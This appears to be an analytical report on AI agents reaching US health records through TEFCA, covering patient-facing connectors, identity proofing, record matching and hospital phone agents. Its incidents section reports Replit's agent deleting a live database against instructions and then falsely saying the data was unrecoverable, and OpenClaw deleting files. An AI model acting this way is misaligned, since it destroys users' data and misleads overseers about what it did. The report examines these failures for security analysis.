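Network operators who cannot verify that a clinic is treating a patient can at least ask the patient. TEFCA's individual access purpose comes close to this, because patients sign up for an app that requests their records for them. The AI agents whose access to US health records is best documented work for patients in this way. Hospitals also use agents, but it is much harder to find out what those agents can open or how often they make mistakes.

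### Agents that work for patients

HealthEx, an individual access provider under TEFCA, gathers people's medical records for them. On 8 September 2026 it released a connector for Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched the same day. HealthEx (2026) describes how the connector works. After a person verifies their identity, HealthEx locates their records across the network and, with their consent, retrieves them. The records appear in a web app called HealthEx Wallet, where the person chooses which care sites' records to share with Muse. Muse can then prepare a summary for a doctor's visit or point out that a referral never led to an appointment. It must ask before it acts, even to set a reminder, and the person can disconnect the records at any time.

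The records include diagnoses, medications, lab results, clinical notes, imaging reports and prescription history, according to the Medicare app directory's entry for *HealthEx*. According to *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Pennic, 2026), people can also choose which care encounters to include, so someone could presumably share a hospital's heart clinic visits and leave out a psychiatric admission.

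HealthEx queries the network on Muse's behalf, so the hospital sees HealthEx as the requester and has no sign that an AI agent will read the answer. This matters less than it did with the referral coordinator's borrowed login, because patients may share their own records with anyone. Muse's speed also matters less, because each person's agent can open only that person's records. The risk of bulk access is at HealthEx, which holds many people's records.

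As HealthEx describes it, the approval step covers what Muse does but not what it reads. A chart contains text written by others, and a personal agent may also have access to its owner's email. That would combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world, which the scheme by Parkinson and colleagues would refuse outright. Muse's main protection is that a person approves each action, so its safety depends heavily on whether people read what they are approving.

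Disconnecting should stop Muse from reading more data, but HealthEx does not say whether Meta then deletes what Muse has already received. HIPAA may not protect that data, because a new federal privacy rule defines a "personal health application" as a consumer app that is not managed by an organisation under HIPAA or its contractor. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, gives TEFCA's individual access apps as an example. Meta's handling of the data probably depends on its own terms and on consumer law.

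Muse is one of several AI products that get records this way. CMS's *HealthEx* page names Microsoft Copilot Health and the fitness-tracker company WHOOP as partners, and describes consent that covers what is shared, with whom and for how long. In January 2026 HealthEx connected its service to Anthropic's Claude. HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude retrieves only a specific portion of the record. This resembles task-based permission, but how closely depends on who chooses the portion. If Claude chooses, the arrangement limits how much it normally reads but not how much it could read.

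Most of these accounts are companies' descriptions of their own products. HealthEx's September announcement gives no figures for how many people have connected their records, how often they refuse an action Muse proposes, or how often something goes wrong.

### An insurer's route to the chart

In November, the US insurer Oscar Health announced a partnership with HealthEx. Members can opt in while they set up their online account, and HealthEx then retrieves their records from hospitals, clinics and laboratories into the Oscar app. The records also feed Oscar's AI product, Oswell. *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records* (Pennic, 2026) calls this one of the first working uses of individual access by an insurer. Health plans usually learn about a new member from claims, which arrive weeks or months after the care. Having the records on the first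 day could help Oscar notice much sooner that a new member needs a repeat scan, for example.

Whether hospitals can decline a TEFCA query depends on its purpose. If the insurer Oscar queried in its own name, for payment or health care operations, hospitals could decline. With a member's consent, the query becomes an individual access request, which hospitals generally cannot decline, even though the records still go to Oscar.

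That seems fair if the member understands the choice, since the member has the right to the records. But members make this choice while clicking through a series of forms to set up an insurance account, and the control depends almost entirely on that one decision, which may take a few seconds. Nothing suggests that Oscar has misused any records.

### Proving who the patient is

Hospitals worry about a more basic question, which is whether the person behind the app is the patient at all. The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation SOP* (2026), in force since 3 August, sets out how an individual access request has to work:

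1. An approved identity company checks who the person is, to a standard that NIST calls Identity Assurance Level 2. It must be able to verify twelve details, including name, date of birth, address, mobile number and driving licence number.
2. The identity company puts the verified details in a digital token and signs it. The token expires after a short time and names the app provider it is for.
3. The app provider sends the query with the verified name, date of birth and full address, plus an email address or mobile number. It attaches the token to every stage of the search, from finding the patient to fetching documents.
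4. The hospital's system looks for a match and responds in one of two ways.

In the first response mode, the hospital returns the address of its own login service, and the patient signs in there with a password or passkey. A possible match on name and date of birth is enough, because the login will confirm the patient's identity. In the second mode, the hospital relies on the verified identity and releases the records without a separate login, so the details must match only one patient. Hospitals can currently choose either mode, but the Sequoia Project intends to make the second compulsory "as soon as practicable".

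The token gives hospitals evidence from someone other than the asker, which they never get with a treatment query. To get 300,000 charts this way, a company would have to get 300,000 people through an identity check, which is much harder than typing "treatment" into a field. But the procedure only encourages the responding side to check the token's signature and compare the verified identity with the patient in the request. A hospital that skips those checks has to trust the app provider, as it did before.

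The token also has no field for an AI agent. It identifies the patient and the app provider to the hospital, so an investigator who wanted to know whether Muse or Oswell later read the chart would have to ask the app provider.

In the first mode, a patient with accounts at six hospitals may find it easiest to give an agent all six passwords, repeating the old mistake of sharing logins. Each hospital's log would then show the patient signing in, just as the Ohio clinic's log showed the coordinator.

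### The dispute over matching

The Sequoia Project's first draft of the procedure, explained in its April briefing *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026), was stricter on hospitals. From August 2027, every responding organisation would have had to release records based on a verified identity, even if it also offered a login. It would have had to respond if the app provider showed that the patient had consented and if first name, last name, date of birth and any four other details matched. Hospitals could have accepted a looser match but could not have required a stricter one.

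A name, a birth date and one address would have been enough to provide the seven matching details, because street address, city, state and zip code count as four of them. That is still a strong match, because two people with the same name and birth date rarely live at the same address. The draft also let an unverified street address typed in by the patient count towards the seven.

The American Hospital Association made three main complaints about the draft procedure in *AHA Comments on TEFCA Individual Access Procedure* (2026), a letter of 24 April. First, HIPAA requires hospitals to verify the identity and authority of anyone who requests a record, but the draft would have had them accept an app provider's statement that the patient had consented. Second, nobody had tested the new consent process or validated the matching rule. Third, hospitals would still be liable if an app provider misrepresented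 a patient's consent, because companies that request data in this way are not themselves bound by HIPAA. The association asked for a delay until Congress or regulators could protect hospitals that followed the procedure.

The liability complaint looks stronger now that patients are suing hospitals for answering false treatment queries. The worry about matching is also reasonable, because a nationwide search gives many chances for error. Suppose that each of k record holders has a small chance ε of wrongly returning a stranger who resembles the patient, and that their errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong match in a single search is

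1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With an error rate ε of one in a million and 10,000 record holders, this is about 1%, so errors too rare for any single hospital to notice could affect one patient in a hundred.

The final procedure gave the hospitals much of what they wanted. It dropped the consent process and its matching rule, and each hospital applies its own matching policy. Providers can still verify requests, according to the American Hospital Association's *Updated TEFCA Recognized Coordinating Entity procedures retains provider verification*. The association did not get the legal protection it asked for, which a network's procedure could not have provided.

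The procedure includes a second check for wrong matches, which becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027. When a hospital using the second mode returns a match, the app provider must compare the returned details with what it knows about its customer before it requests any documents. If they don't fit, it must reject the match, discard the patient identifier and notify the record holder. If this check caught 95% of wrong matches in the example, the share of searches that fetched a stranger's chart would fall from 1% to about 0.05%. If someone collected these notices, the network could also count wrong matches.

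The last safeguard is the patient, who may notice that the records belong to another person. If the patient reports this to the app provider, the provider must notify the record holder and delete the records. The record holder, such as a hospital, will then probably have to report a breach.

AI agents make patients less likely to notice when another person's records are mixed into their own. Someone who reads the full chart will usually notice an operation they never had, but someone who reads only an agent's summary may see "history of mild kidney disease" and assume that a doctor forgot to mention it. The agent might also add the other person's prescriptions to the patient's medication list. An agent could help catch these errors by comparing every document with the patient's age, sex and earlier history, but a developer would have to build that comparison, and the procedure does not require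 it.

Hospitals will also have less time to sort out doubtful requests. The new HIPAA rule cuts the deadline for answering a patient's request from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. Hospitals have 240 days from the rule's publication to comply, so the shorter deadline applies from mid-July 2027 if the rule came out on 19 November as scheduled.

### Agents that work for hospitals

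On 17 November 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced that four functions of Amazon Connect Health, an AI agent that answers hospitals' phones, were generally available. The agent books appointments, handles prescription renewals, resets passwords for patient portals and answers routine questions. Pennic (2026) reports in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that callers verify their identity once against the hospital's record system and can then move between tasks in the same conversation. The agent follows the hospital's scheduling rules about which type of visit a patient needs and which clinician can provide it.

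The scheduling rules are a sensible control because they limit the agent's choices whatever the caller says. The single identity check is more worrying because it covers both booking an appointment, where a mistake is a nuisance, and resetting a portal password, which gives access to the patient's chart. That password also protects the patient when a hospital chooses the first response mode for individual access. A stranger who passed the phone check could reset the password and then approve an app of their own.

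A human receptionist can fall for the same trick, and callers have long talked call centres into resetting passwords. The agent may well be more consistent, because it has no reason to skip a question when the queue is long. But a flaw in its check would be present on every call at every hospital with the same settings. For password resets only, a hospital could require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the phone number on file.

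The companies that make record systems are also building agents. Epic presented an agent platform at its users' meeting in August 2026 (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). An agent inside the record system has a security advantage because the supplier can put the role check and the log entry directly in its path. An outside company's agent often has to use whatever login or interface it can get.

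The LTPAC Health IT Collaborative, the long-term care group that objected to dropping audit-trail requirements, warned in the same letter that automated tools may let outside companies stay continuously connected to a record system and change patients' records on their own. It said this often happens without regard to HIPAA's rules on minimum necessary access and accountability. The group's members run or supply nursing homes and similar services, so they are in a position to see the problem, but the group describes what such tools may do without counting how often they have done it.

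A bot that opens the wrong chart compromises a patient's privacy. Putting a note in the wrong chart is riskier in one respect, because the next doctor may act on the error. Other hospitals can also retrieve it through the network and store it as their own, and correcting the original doesn't correct those copies.

### Failures outside health care

In three incidents outside health care, valid access led to harm, either through an agent's actions or through the use of its credentials. The agent itself did something wrong in only two of them.

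Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to a company's customer database, often one run by Salesforce, using a token instead of a password. Over about ten days in August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift's owner, Salesloft, to export data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift. Google's security researchers said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

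Salesforce's permission checks worked as designed and accepted the stolen tokens because they were genuine. The thieves deleted the records of their export jobs, but the underlying logs survived, and companies could use them to investigate what the thieves had taken. However, there was no way to tell that the tokens had changed hands. Tying each token to a key held by Drift would have provided one, unless the thieves had also stolen the key.

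An employee's account could have failed in a similar way, as the stolen login at Memorial did for a year. But a thief with only a password often faces a second login step, which this kind of token bypasses. An employee's login also normally opens one company's data, while Salesloft held tokens for hundreds of companies. Drift's use of AI made no difference to the theft, but the theft matters here because agents need connections like these to be useful, and the companies that supply agents will collect many of them. HealthEx is in a comparable position. TEFCA's identity tokens expire quickly, which limits what a thief could do with one, but the records already in people's Wallets depend on HealthEx's own security.

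The second incident involved Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. It deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, which was false.

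The agent's account could change the live database, so the only safeguard against deletion was an instruction to leave everything alone. A human programmer with the same access could also have deleted it, and programmers have done such things by accident, though few would do so right after being given that instruction. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones, which is the kind of ordinary access control that identity specialists recommend for any account. The agent also made a false statement about restoring the data, which shows why investigators should prefer logs to an agent's own description of events.

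In the third case, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She said it then deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A human assistant at the same computer could also have deleted files, but would probably have asked first and would certainly have been slower. An account limited to reading and labelling email would have prevented the loss regardless of the agent's reasoning.

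Axios also mentions that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A hospital has less freedom to do that, because ONC considers that interfering with automated access can count as information blocking.

The Replit and OpenClaw cases fit the view that most agent failures come from careless permissions, since both agents had much wider access than their tasks needed. Neither agent was well managed, so these cases are not evidence that a well-managed agent is safe. The Drift case fits the careless-permissions view less well, because Drift had its own credentials, separate from any employee's, and that separation did not stop whoever stole them.

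### Why nobody knows the failure rate

Three incidents say very little about how often agents misuse valid access. If agents complete n tasks and misuse their access in a fraction r of them, and a fraction d of those failures becomes public, the number of known incidents K is roughly

K = r × n × d, so r = K / (n × d).

Public reports of agent failures can't establish a failure rate, because we don't know how many tasks agents have completed or what share of failures become public. Even the number of reported failures depends on how widely someone searches. Suppose there are three. If agents had completed 100,000 comparable tasks and a tenth of failures became public, the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000. If they had completed a billion tasks and half of failures became public, it would be 6 in a billion. The first rate is 50,000 times the second.

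Companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents complete correctly or how many they get wrong. Routine successes, such as an agent preparing fifty referrals correctly, aren't newsworthy, and a hospital that finds an agent has opened the wrong patient's chart has little reason to announce it unless the law requires a notice. Suppliers publish selected success stories. A hospital would learn more by keeping its own count, but it would need many tasks to rule out a low failure rate. As a rule of thumb, if n tasks pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 10,000 referrals without a failure, that is about one in 3,300, or about 300 failures a year at a million referrals a year.

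Simulated tests, such as those in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, have a known number of attempts, so failure rates can be calculated. But because researchers design the scenarios to expose a weakness, the rates don't carry over to everyday use in a clinic. They are more useful for comparing models, or the same model with and without a control.

The known incidents are also the kind that people notice. A missing database stops an application from working, and a theft of data from hundreds of companies prompts hundreds of security teams to investigate. An agent that reads one more patient chart than its task requires is harder to notice, because the chart remains intact, the referrals still go out, and the patient sees nothing to complain about.
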